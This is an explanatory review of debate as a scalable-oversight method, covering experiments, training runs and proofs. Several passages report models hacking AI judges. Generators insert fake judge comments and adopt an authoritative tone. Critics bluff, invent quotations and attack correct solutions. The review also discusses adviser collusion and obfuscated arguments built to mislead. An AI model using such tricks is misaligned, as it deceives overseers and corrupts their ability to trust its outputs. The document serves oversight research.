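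Neither side had to defend something it believed to be false, and the labels could serve as rewards in training. The researchers could check every label by using test cases and hidden answer grids to see which solutions were right.

Each judge's score was its macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies right solutions and wrong ones. This prevents a judge from scoring well by approving everything. If 74% of solutions were right, a judge that approved them all would be 74% accurate but have a macro-F1 of only about 43%.

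| Task | Debater | Judge | Problems solved alone, debater and judge | Change in macro-F1 with a critic, in points | Judge checked the claims, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
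| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |

The critic helped three pairs considerably and made no significant difference to the other two. In the three pairs it helped, the judge's rate of approving wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while its rate of rejecting right ones hardly changed. Reducing wrong approvals is more useful for training than reducing wrong rejections, because approving a wrong solution rewards the reasoning that produced it.

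Every debater was better at checking solutions than at solving the problems, but this was not enough to produce a gain in two of the pairs. In the three successful pairs, the critic could also tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could by reading the solution alone. The critic was slightly worse at this than the judge in the gpt-oss pair, which gained nothing, and only 0.7 points better in the weaker Qwen pair, which also gained nothing.

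The judge also had to test the critic's claims. For example, a critic might supply an input that should make the program fail, and the judge could work through the program with that input. The successful judges usually ran such checks. The gpt-oss judge often stopped checking once a critic was present and summarised the two opinions instead.

The weak critics and the careless judges were in the same two pairs, so we can't tell from the experiment which problem mattered more. Five pairs are also too few to establish a general rule. The size of the benefit depended on the wording of the instructions too, and the stronger Qwen pair's gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 when the judge had a simpler prompt.

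Argument after the critic's opening statement did not help. In 94% to 99% of cases on the successful pairs, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as those who saw the full debate. A developer who wants accurate labels could therefore ask for one independent critique and skip the rebuttals.

In the successful pairs, the judge's final score was within three points of the critic's. The judge was relying on the critic's ability, which is safe only if the critic is trying to be right. Elasky and colleagues did not train their critics to win, and a critic trained to win might raise plausible objections to correct programs.

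### How the gap in ability affects oversight

People may one day have to judge AI systems that are much further ahead of them than these debaters were of their judges. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how the chance of successful oversight changes with this gap. They had AI models play four games in which a supervisor tries to stop another model from deceiving it or escaping its control. One of the games was debate, with the judge as the supervisor.

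Each model received one Elo rating as a supervisor and another as an opponent. A supervisor rated 400 points below its opponent has this chance of winning:

1 / (1 + 10^(400/400)) = 1/11, or about 9%

That calculation uses skill at the particular game. A 400-point lead in general ability can have a larger or smaller effect, depending on how much general ability helps each side. The researchers measured general ability by the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, and fitted lines relating those ratings to skill in each game.

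The researchers then estimated the chance of successfully overseeing a model with a 400-point lead in general ability. The developer could do this in stages, using a trusted model to supervise a somewhat stronger one, which would then supervise the next, but every stage had to succeed.

| Game | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which villagers try to identify a hidden killer | 13.5% |
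| Finding a backdoor hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Preventing an AI system's escape in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

The estimate for debate is only 1.7 percentage points better than guessing, since a judge who guesses between two answers is right half the time. A player who guesses in the other games almost never wins, which makes debate appear far ahead.

The fitted lines are more encouraging. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, judges did better as their general ability rose, while more capable debaters were no better at beating the judge. This suggests that the quality of the judge matters more than the strength of the debaters, as Irving and Askell had hoped, but more capable judges may simply have known more of the answers. On BoolQ, a second question set, neither side's performance changed much with ability. Engels and colleagues also instructed their models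 to deceive rather than training them to, so the results may underestimate how well a model trained to deceive would do.

### Cooperation in place of argument

If a weak judge can't settle a dispute between expert models, the models could try to settle it themselves. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this based on human mediation. Two models answer a question independently. If they disagree, each reads the other's reasoning, lists every point of conflict and says which of them has the better argument on it. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They repeat this up to five times, and a weaker model makes the final decision.

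One question asked for an intermediate step in making 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the right answer, 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o answered 6. In the debate, GPT-4o had to defend that answer for five rounds, even after its opponent pointed out that its calculation, 3 × 7 + 3, used only three of the numbers. The judge picked the right answer. Under the cooperative rules, GPT-4o could have changed its answer as soon as it recognized the mistake.

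The researchers used difficult multiple-choice questions from three collections and kept those on which exactly one of the two models was right at first. The table shows average accuracy with two small models as judges:

| Procedure | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
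| Two advisers who never interact | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Cooperative procedure | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| First answer of the stronger adviser | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

The cooperative procedure beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of advisers, judge and question set. When the researchers rebalanced the questions so that each adviser was initially right about half the time, the cooperative procedure won in 11 of 12. Debate did worse than showing the judge two separate cases, so on these questions the exchange of arguments seems to have confused the judge.

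However, the cooperative procedure was not clearly better than simpler options. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, it did worse than two separate advisers. Averaged over both pairs, a developer would have done slightly better by ignoring the judge and always accepting the stronger model's first answer.

The judge also had little effect on the outcome. In the cases Jiang and colleagues examined, the two adviser models reached agreement 607 times, and the judge accepted their answer 605 times. The procedure's accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on how often the advisers agreed on the correct answer. When they agreed on a false one, which the researchers call an agreement trap, the judge almost never corrected it.

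### What a defender of debate can reply

Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers follow their instructions and reason reliably. Debate is meant for situations where nobody can assume this. A model trying to mislead its supervisor could persuade the other adviser or, if the two are copies with the same aim, agree with it. A judge who accepts nearly every agreement would then approve the lie. Training would make the problem worse if it rewarded the advisers for convincing the judge, because agreeing with each other would be the surest way to do so.

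Debate gives one model a reason to expose the other's manipulation. Julian Michael, first author of the New York University study with skilled human debaters, was asked in *Empirical Progress on Debate* whether rewarding persuasion would teach models to manipulate. He replied that supervisors have to rely on the opposing debater to point out manipulation, and that judges could reject arguments made in bad faith.

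Jiang and colleagues think that a fundamentally dishonest model would be about as dangerous under either procedure. Their results give this view some support, since their debate judges were right only about half the time, even with an opponent there to object. Engels and colleagues add that advanced debaters might collude despite their opposing roles. Still, an opponent with an incentive to object offers some protection, unlike an adviser with an incentive to agree.

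Nobody can settle this from the 2026 results, because the researchers did not make either adviser defend an answer it knew to be false. They told advisers to flatter the other side and seek quick agreement, but the advisers could still argue for what they believed. Those instructions changed accuracy by less than one percentage point on a set of science questions. A fairer test would give one adviser a false answer and reward it for persuading the judge to accept that answer, under both sets of rules.

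Here too, which procedure worked better depended on the judge's ability. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, the cooperative procedure beat debate by an average of 6.3 points for the weakest judges, but debate led by about three points for stronger ones. This fits Irving and Askell's idea that debate helps only above some threshold of judging ability, although it doesn't show where people would fall on that scale.

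### What AI judges can show about people

In Khan and colleagues' hidden-story experiment, debate, consultancy and judging alone ranked in the same order for AI judges as for people. This agreement did not reliably hold for the questions about unfamiliar technologies. Debate corrected people's mistakes on those questions, but Carro and colleagues found that it brought no comparable gain for most of the weaker models.

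A failure with AI judges is weak evidence that debate would fail with people. The models may already know the answers, as most of them did for the questions about the technologies. Kenton and colleagues also suggest that judging a debate is unfamiliar to models because developers train them mainly to answer questions directly. Success with AI judges may not carry over to people either. The AI judges that benefited from a critic of computer code could trace a program step by step, which many people can't do.

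Michael says in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that models are not very good judges or debaters, and that making debate work will probably require a great deal of human feedback. AI judges can still reduce the number of human experiments by showing which rules and tricks are worth testing with people. Researchers can then show people the same written debates. They would need about 350 independent human judgements under each set of rules to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 60% to 70%, which is within the range of the larger human studies.

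Such an experiment could also test the condition that Elasky and colleagues identified. Researchers would first ask people to label solutions without help and compare their accuracy with the critic's. They would then show them the critique and record whether they tried the critic's counterexample or accepted the critique without checking it.

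## Training models through debate

Most experiments with AI debaters use models that are prompted to argue. Training models by rewarding them for winning, as in the 2018 proposal, is a harder test of the judge because it strengthens any habit that persuades the judge, including tricks that a prompted model would almost never try.

A simplified calculation shows how training can spread a trick that selecting among a few arguments would usually miss. Suppose that one argument in 1,000 contains a trick that wins 90% of debates, and that ordinary arguments win 50%. If a researcher picks the most persuasive of 16 arguments, as Khan and colleagues did, there is less than a 2% chance that any of the 16 contains the trick. Now suppose that each round of training makes an argument more common in proportion to how often it wins. The trick becomes 1.8 times as common relative to ordinary arguments in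 each round, and after 12 rounds more than half of all arguments contain it.

This is good news if the trick is to quote the decisive passage, and bad news if it is to sound certain.

### Early training runs

The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an early attempt with versions of Claude 2, which argued about stories hidden from an AI judge. The debaters learned to win more often, but the judge was not clearly more accurate with more skilful debaters. The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% when the researcher also trained it using the correct answers.

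*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports that training a small model, Llama 3 8B, to debate made the judge about four percentage points more accurate, although the judge was not trained on the debates. Training a single adviser to persuade the judge brought no such gain. With training, debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story under debate, while advisers quoted less and repeated themselves. The debaters that did best with this judge also did best with a second judge they had never trained against (correlation 0.98). For advisers the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned the quirks of one judge.

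In both experiments the researchers assigned the sides, so the models spent half their training defending wrong answers. A developer, however, wants to train a model to choose good answers itself.

### Google DeepMind's experiment

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in August 2026. One player, the generator, solves a mathematics problem. A second player, the critic, looks for reasons to reject the solution, and a weaker model judges. Each round has four steps:

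1. The generator reasons in private and writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the solution, reasons in private and writes a critique. Its limit is 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times.
4. The generator's reward is the share of the eight votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six votes favour the generator, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

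The two rewards always add up to one, apart from penalties for breaking the rules on length and format, so one player can gain only if the other loses. A single model, of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, learns both roles. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays the same throughout training. It could solve about 67% of the test problems alone. The generator started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

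The problems resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult contest for school students. In the debate training, the researchers used the known answers only to measure the results. For comparison, they also trained the generator with the same judge but no critic, which is ordinary RLAIF, and separately with the right answers as the reward, which should give close to the best possible result.

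In their summary of the work, Kenton and colleagues explain that after training, a developer would keep only the generator's first solution. They compare the critic to a determined defence lawyer. The critic may argue against a correct solution, or even lie, as long as the pressure improves the generator's solutions.

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge who sees only the solution | 3 | 72.6% |
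| Judge who also sees a critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| Right answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Replacing the judge with the right answers raised peak accuracy by 4.67 percentage points, before rounding. Adding a critic raised it by 2.11 points. Debate therefore recovered this share of the gap:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

The 45% is less precise than it looks because both differences are small. If debate's true peak were 73.7%, the lower end of its 95% interval, and the other two figures were unchanged, the share would be 23%. The figure for right answers also comes from a single run. The researchers estimate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak of the two judged methods, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

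### How long the judge stayed reliable

More importantly, training with a critic kept the generator's accuracy near its peak for many more steps. Without a critic, accuracy fell after the peak even as reward kept rising. On the tasks debate is meant for, developers have no right answers to check against, so they can't tell when to stop training. A method that stays near its peak accuracy is therefore more useful than one that peaks slightly higher and then declines unnoticed.

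Kenton and colleagues traced the difference to the judge. They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, and TN is the number of wrong ones it rejects. FP is the number of wrong solutions it accepts, and FN is the number of correct ones it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to whether solutions are correct scores 0.

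Suppose that 70 of 100 solutions are right. At first the judge accepts 63 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones, which gives an MCC of 0.58. Later the generator learns to sound more convincing, and the judge accepts 69 right solutions and 27 wrong ones. The generator's average reward rises from 0.73 to 0.96, although it solves no more problems than before. The judge's accuracy falls only from 83% to 72%, but its MCC drops to 0.20 because it now accepts nearly everything.

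Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily. The generator learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge or a critic. It did this about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete, and almost always by the time training was 60% complete. It also adopted an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and the judge began to accept claims without justification.

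With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer. The judge kept working through the solutions step by step, and the generator did not start using impersonation, though it still used shortcuts.

Slower learning may account for part of this. To keep the two-player game stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and trained the generator on only half of each batch. A generator that learns slowly takes longer to discover tricks. But slower learning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because debate also reached a higher peak, and accuracy did not collapse after both players seem to have stopped improving, about 40% of the way through.

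A second experiment supports the idea that the arguments themselves helped. The researchers weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge stayed reliable longest with both a critique and the generator's rebuttal, less long with only a critique, and least long with neither. With the rebuttal, the generator was nearly as accurate as it had been under the stronger judge with one critique. The stronger judge had gained nothing from a rebuttal, which matches what Elasky and colleagues found in models that had not trained for debate. More rounds may therefore be worthwhile mainly when the judge is weak.

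Kenton and colleagues also tried telling the generator to give wrong answers. It followed the instruction at first, and sometimes revealed that it was supposed to be wrong. With training, it learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak performance as before. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test because a prompt is easier to override than a learned harmful goal.

### What the critic learned

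The default prompt told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm any solution that was right. The critic often did so early in training, but it received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, right or wrong. By the end, it rarely conceded that a solution was right. A second prompt, which told the critic to make the strongest case against the solution, produced the same behaviour. With both prompts, the critic pointed out steps that the generator really had skipped, but also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

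With the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed, and the judge often accepted its claims. The critic invented quotations from the solution, falsely accused the generator of misreading the problem, and wrote its accusations in bold and capitals.

The good results also depended on the word limits. In early runs without them, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to believe whoever wrote more. Kenton and colleagues add that the generator's accuracy then collapsed, which is why they expect debaters to hack the judge unless the rules restrict them. Even with a 150-word limit, the critic grew more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game, though the generator's accuracy stayed stable.

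A word limit restricts honest critics too. A critic can name a false step in 100 words, but a subtle error may take longer to explain, and a judge who can't follow the explanation may accept the solution. A limit that works for contest mathematics could be much too tight for a critique of a research plan. The critic also moves second and can adapt its attack to the solution, an advantage that a word limit reduces but doesn't remove.

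The researchers then tested whether the critic could do better if it were rewarded whenever the judge reached the correct verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. They trained it on a fixed set of solutions, and it improved slowly. When they instead rewarded the critic for classifying solutions itself, it learned to do so reasonably well. It could therefore learn which solutions were right, but had trouble getting the judge to agree. The judge may have been too reluctant to change its first impression, or its verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from. Debate relies on sound refutations being easy to recognise, but this judge often failed to recognise them.

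Some simpler remedies did worse than the critic. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster hacking than the baseline, and making the generator write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy. Debates that allowed a draw or used a fixed, ready-made critic were no better than having no critic.

### An experiment in which accuracy rose and the judge got worse

Kenton and colleagues compare their study with a concurrent one by another group, which used openly available models and a similar game. The generator in that study also became more accurate during training. With the weaker of two judges, its final accuracy was between that of a generator trained without a critic and that of one trained on the right answers. But the judge got worse, because the critic learned to attack every solution.

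| | Google DeepMind | Concurrent experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the debaters' own model |
| Problems | Contest problems with room for improvement | MATH, an easier set that the model had largely mastered |
| Private reasoning | No artificial restriction | At most 768 tokens (words or parts of words) |
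| Critique | At most 50 to 150 words | At most 768 tokens |
| Judge during training | Reliable for much longer than without a critic | Rejected more and more right solutions |

The decline was steepest in a version where the generator replied to the critique and the critic then had the last word. The critic learned to call the solution correct at first and then condemn it in the final turn, when the generator could no longer answer. It repeated in strong language that the solution was inadequate, often without identifying an error. The decline also occurred with the stronger judge, but more slowly.

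A generator can improve even under a judge this bad because training compares solutions with one another. Suppose a harsh critic gets the judge to reject 80% of right solutions and 95% of wrong ones. Right solutions then earn an average reward of 0.20 and wrong ones 0.05, so the generator still does better by being right. If the critic gets the judge to reject every solution, both kinds earn zero and the generator has nothing to learn from. That would explain why accuracy collapsed in Google DeepMind's runs without word limits but not in this experiment.

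A generator that hacks the judge finds wrong solutions that earn as much reward as right ones, and training then makes those wrong solutions more common. A developer who plans to discard the critic cannot accept this, but can accept some unfair criticism. Unfair criticism would still prevent the developer from using the judge's verdicts to measure quality.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcomes mainly to the choice of problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH questions and judge the solutions, and they think this led the other group to handicap it by cutting its reasoning short. A critic with little time to think and few real errors to find can offer little except rhetoric. This explanation is plausible, but the word limits may matter as much, and the experiments differed in too many ways to separate the causes. The concurrent results also come from a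 single run of each version. The two groups agree on the main danger, since both found that a critic free to write at length learned to exploit the judge.

Kenton and colleagues leave open whether the critic needs training. In Google DeepMind's early trials, a critic that did not train alongside the generator brought no benefit. Kenton and colleagues also cite a test that, instead of training a model, picked the most persuasive of many sampled arguments. In that test, adding a critic made the chosen solutions more accurate, but making the critic more persuasive improved accuracy little further. If that result also holds in training, developers could use a fixed critic and avoid most of the trouble with critics that exploit the judge's weaknesses.

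### Why some judges give way sooner

The two experiments also used different judges. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) studied how much the choice of judge matters when there is no debate. He trained two very small Qwen models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, using frozen judges from several model families. Each judge saw a solution and gave a one-word verdict on whether it was right.

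In the 12 combinations of model and judge, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four percentage points, although the judges accepted more and more answers. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 33% to 2% while the judge's acceptance rate rose from 62% to 100%. Most of the accepted wrong answers that Wang examined were fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake in the set-up or the arithmetic.

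One theory is that hacking speeds up as the model's ability approaches its judge's. Wang tested this by comparing pairs of model-judge combinations. In one pair, the judge with the larger lead over its model was hacked sooner, after about 26 steps instead of 90, but it was also the weaker of the two judges. Across all 12 combinations, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training ended up less deeply fooled (correlation −0.69). Size was a poor guide across model families, as three judges with seven or eight billion parameters ended up fooled to very different degrees.

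One of those three was a version of Llama 3.1 8B, the weaker judge in the concurrent debate experiment. It accepted 28% of wrong answers before training and 76% later. The two debate experiments may therefore disagree partly because this judge is easily swayed. The link is indirect, because Wang's judges were swayed into accepting wrong answers, whereas the judge in the debates was swayed into rejecting right ones. The judge was also at least as large as the model being trained in all but one of Wang's combinations, so Wang does not present the results as a clean test of weak judges with strong models.

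The practical lesson for developers is to test whether a judge can tell right answers from wrong ones before training begins, and to keep testing it on problems with known answers. Kenton and colleagues also found that the judge was fooled sooner when they used only a fifth of their training problems. They suggest that a trick for fooling the judge works on nearly every problem, whereas a mathematical skill works on only some, so a model can learn the trick from fewer examples.

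Training can also fail without hacking. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried prover-estimator debate, in which one model breaks a claim into smaller claims and a second estimates how likely each is to be true. The first model hardly changed during training, and the second was right only about 60% of the time and did not improve. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn. Their models had between one and eight billion parameters and often could not produce smaller claims relevant to the original, so the result is weak evidence of what larger models would learn.

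### No one has trained debaters with human judges

All of these training runs used an AI model as the judge. No published run appears to have trained debaters on verdicts that people gave during training. Anthropic listed human judges as a next step after its 2023 experiment. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* came closest, because its judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had trained to imitate people's verdicts in the earlier story debates. Those people did not judge the newly trained debaters.

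The obvious obstacle is the time people would need to judge the debates. The concurrent experiment held 512 debates at each step, or about 51,000 in a run of 100 steps. At five minutes per debate, judging them all would take people more than 4,000 hours. The reward model in the 2018 proposal would judge most of them instead. But it is another fixed judge, and debaters could find its faults, so people would have to keep judging new debates as the arguments changed.

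It is hard to guess how far the present results apply to people. A person would probably notice a solution that contains fake comments from the judge. The critics' long and confident attacks are more worrying, since style seems to sway human judges too. Contest mathematics is also unusual in having definite answers, and Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive nonsense to be harder to detect in subjects without them. Even in mathematics, their judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and finding a flaw in the reasoning does not settle that.

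Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people more reliably than it helped weaker AI models, and they are therefore wary of fully automated training when the stakes are high. Kenton and colleagues expect AI models to do the judging anyway, because a single attempt at a task can now run to millions of tokens, too many for a person to assess quickly. They would have people write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the design. An audit could start with transcripts from early and late in a training run, to check whether human judges become less accurate at the same point as the AI judge does.

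## What has been proved about debate and what the proofs assume about judges

Unlike an experiment, a proof about debate can rule out every dishonest trick at once, by showing that the honest side has a strategy that wins whatever the other side does. To get that certainty, theorists replace the human judge with something simpler, usually an algorithm that never makes a mistake on a small enough question. The theorem then shows how large a question debate can answer correctly with such a judge.

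### From quick checks to PSPACE

Complexity theorists sort problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. P, the class from OpenAI's pilot debates, contains the problems a computer can solve quickly, meaning that the number of steps may grow like n² or n³ with the length n of the question, but not like 2ⁿ. NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly. Seating 200 wedding guests so that no two enemies share a table may take a very long search, but anyone can check a finished plan in minutes.

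PSPACE is the set of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes working out who wins at Go when the number of turns is limited, because a program can explore one line of play at a time and reuse its memory for the next. PSPACE also includes all of NP, and most theorists believe it is far larger.

Irving and colleagues linked these classes to ways of supervising an AI system. A quick judge who answers alone can handle P. A quick judge who checks evidence supplied by an adviser can handle NP. An opponent's reply adds another layer, and so does each further turn. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, a quick judge watching two perfect debaters can decide any question in PSPACE.

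For example, suppose Alice claims that there is an x from 1 to 10 such that, for every y from 1 to 10, x² + y is not a square number. Checking every pair would take 100 sums. In a debate, Alice picks x, Bob picks y, and the judge does one sum. If Alice picks 3, Bob picks 7 and wins, because 9 + 7 = 16. If she picks 5, Bob loses, because he would need a y of 11 to reach the next square, 36. Her claim is true, so she can always win by choosing well.

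If y may go up to 30, the claim becomes false. Whatever x Alice picks, Bob can answer 2x + 1, which always gives the next square. A longer claim, with more alternations of "there is" and "for every", gives the debaters more turns, but the judge still has only one sum to check.

Irving and colleagues also described a debate about counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are 78,499 primes up to a million, which is one too many. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range. At least one of those figures must be wrong, and Bob says which. They split that half in the same way, and after about 20 splits they reach a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. For numbers of up to 100 digits, about 330 splits would be enough.

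The theorem assumes that the judge's final check is always right and that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power. Bob has to know which half Alice miscounted, and for 100-digit numbers no real computer could count the primes to find out. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. They took it as a sign that a judge's limits need not restrict what debaters can learn to answer.

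### A judge with limited patience

The theorem lets a debate run as long as the question requires. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) studied a judge who stops listening after a fixed number of arguments.

In their model, the right answer is a number from 0 to 1 that depends on a list of facts. Each debater names an answer, then they take turns revealing N facts each. The judge starts with accurate probabilities and updates them correctly after each fact. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate wins. The model leaves out lies about individual facts, because an opponent could expose them.

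If the answer depends on no more than N facts, the truth wins, because an honest debater can reveal all of them alone. If it depends on even one more, the error can be as large as the scale allows. Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question that cause trouble, which a building with 11 locks can illustrate when each debater has ten turns:

- **One side has more to prove.** Alice says truthfully that every lock is shut. She has to show all 11, while Bob only has to avoid helping her.
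- **Everything depends on the last fact.** The question is whether the number of shut locks is odd or even. If each lock is equally likely to be open or shut, the judge is still at 50% after seeing ten of them.
- **Objections are cheaper than answers.** Bob reports that a lock is broken, and Alice has to spend a turn showing that someone has fitted a bolt beside it.

Debate works better when each fact is a separate piece of evidence for or against a conclusion. Each piece then multiplies or divides the odds, and both sides present their strongest ones. Suppose the judge starts at even odds and each side has two turns. Alice's evidence multiplies the odds in her favour by 4 and 3, and Bob's divides them by 3 and 2. The judge ends at 2 to 1, or 67%, for Alice. But debate can still fail when one side's case consists of many small points. If Bob has ten weaker pieces left that he had no turn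 to present, and each would divide the odds by 1.2, the right figure is about 24%.

The judge in the model reasons perfectly, so these failures don't come from bias, and choosing better judges would not prevent them. Kovařík and Carey suggest that a debate is probably a poor guide to the truth if reversing the order of speaking changes the debaters' scores a great deal.

### Errors that nobody can find

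Real debaters also have limited computing power, so they may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano encountered this problem in OpenAI's physics debates, and *Debate update* explains why they could not write a rule to prevent it.

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with a 1,000-step argument. Exactly one step is wrong, and neither debater can tell which. A judge who checks one step at random has a 0.1% chance of catching the error. Checking 100 different steps raises the chance to 10%, and checking 500 raises it to 50%.

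Bob knows the conclusion is false, but to win he has to point to the bad step. If he guesses, he will nearly always pick a sound step, the judge will find nothing wrong with it, and Bob will lose. He could instead say that there is an error somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about an honest argument of 1,000 steps.

The judge would see almost the same debate in both cases. If the judge initially considers sound and obfuscated arguments equally likely, and one random step passes the check, the probability that the argument is sound rises only from 50% to 50.03%. The judge will reject long honest arguments if they accept Bob's complaint, and accept obfuscated ones if they dismiss it.

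Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers made by multiplying two secret primes. A standard test shows that the number is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater could argue that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. One of those statements must be false, but an honest debater who knew which would be well on the way to factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this argument would fool judges for long, because they could learn to distrust arguments of its type. They were more worried about the physics arguments, which looked like honest ones.

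They also gave a method for building such arguments. The liar picks a related subclaim that would support the false answer and has about a 50% chance of being true even though the answer is wrong. The liar then defends that subclaim the same way, and repeats the process with each new subclaim. Eventually the liar is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

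Barnes and Christiano diagrammed honest arguments about physics. Each diagram contained around 30 claims, though it covered less than half of the argument. At the ends of the branches, the debaters disagreed by at most four percentage points (100% against 96%). To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

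They concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, the class of problems debate can settle shrinks from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly NP with a checker who may toss coins and accept a small risk of error. This leaves out much of what experts know. An expert may have good reason, from years of experience, to be 90% sure of something without being able to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

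### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoided the problem by making Alice write out every step. They called the method doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The dishonest debater may have unlimited computing power.

Suppose a model drafts a long contract. Alice justifies it in steps small enough for a person to check, Bob points to one step he thinks is wrong, and a person checks only that step. If there is an error, an honest Bob can always find it by working through the steps himself. The number of human judgements stays the same whether the argument has a thousand steps or a million, and the honest side's work grows only slightly faster than the length of the argument.

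That version assumes that a person always gives the same answer to the same question. A second version allows for disagreement. In one example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out a study, saying that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, raters vote on whether the study has a clear flaw, and Alice wins if the share who say it does is close enough to 75%.

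This version needs a further condition, because many small errors in such estimates could add up. The condition is that if every human probability shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than Kδ, for some constant K. The number of judgements then grows with K² but not with the length of the argument.

A fixed number of judgements can still be very large. With K equal to 1, the published formula requires about 20 million votes on the disputed step, because the protocol compares the raters' share with Alice's estimate to within a sixth of a percentage point. The researchers also checked the theorem with the proof assistant Lean, using different constants. The theorem is useful for showing how the required work grows, but not for estimating how many raters a developer would have to hire.

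The larger limitation is that someone must be able to write the argument out in full. As *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, an argument that is short when written for an AI system to check may be impossibly long when written for a person to check. If the length is cubed, for instance, 1,000 steps become a billion. The debaters must also predict accurately what people would say about any step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens if people answer some of the questions wrongly.

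### Probabilities instead of accusations

Splitting a claim into subclaims and following only one of them keeps debates short, but it brings back obfuscated arguments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the second debater's task. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.

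When they reach a subclaim that a person can judge, Alice receives

reward = s × (h − p)

where p is Bob's probability, h is 1 if the person judges the subclaim true and 0 if not, and s is +1 if Alice said "too low" and −1 if she said "too high". Bob receives the opposite.

Suppose one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a probability of 90%. If Alice picks one and says "too low", she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, so on average she gains nothing. Now suppose all ten are true, Alice knows it, and a dishonest Bob still says 90%. She gains 0.1 every time. Her average reward therefore differs between two cases that previously looked the same to the judge, and nobody has to find the false subclaim.

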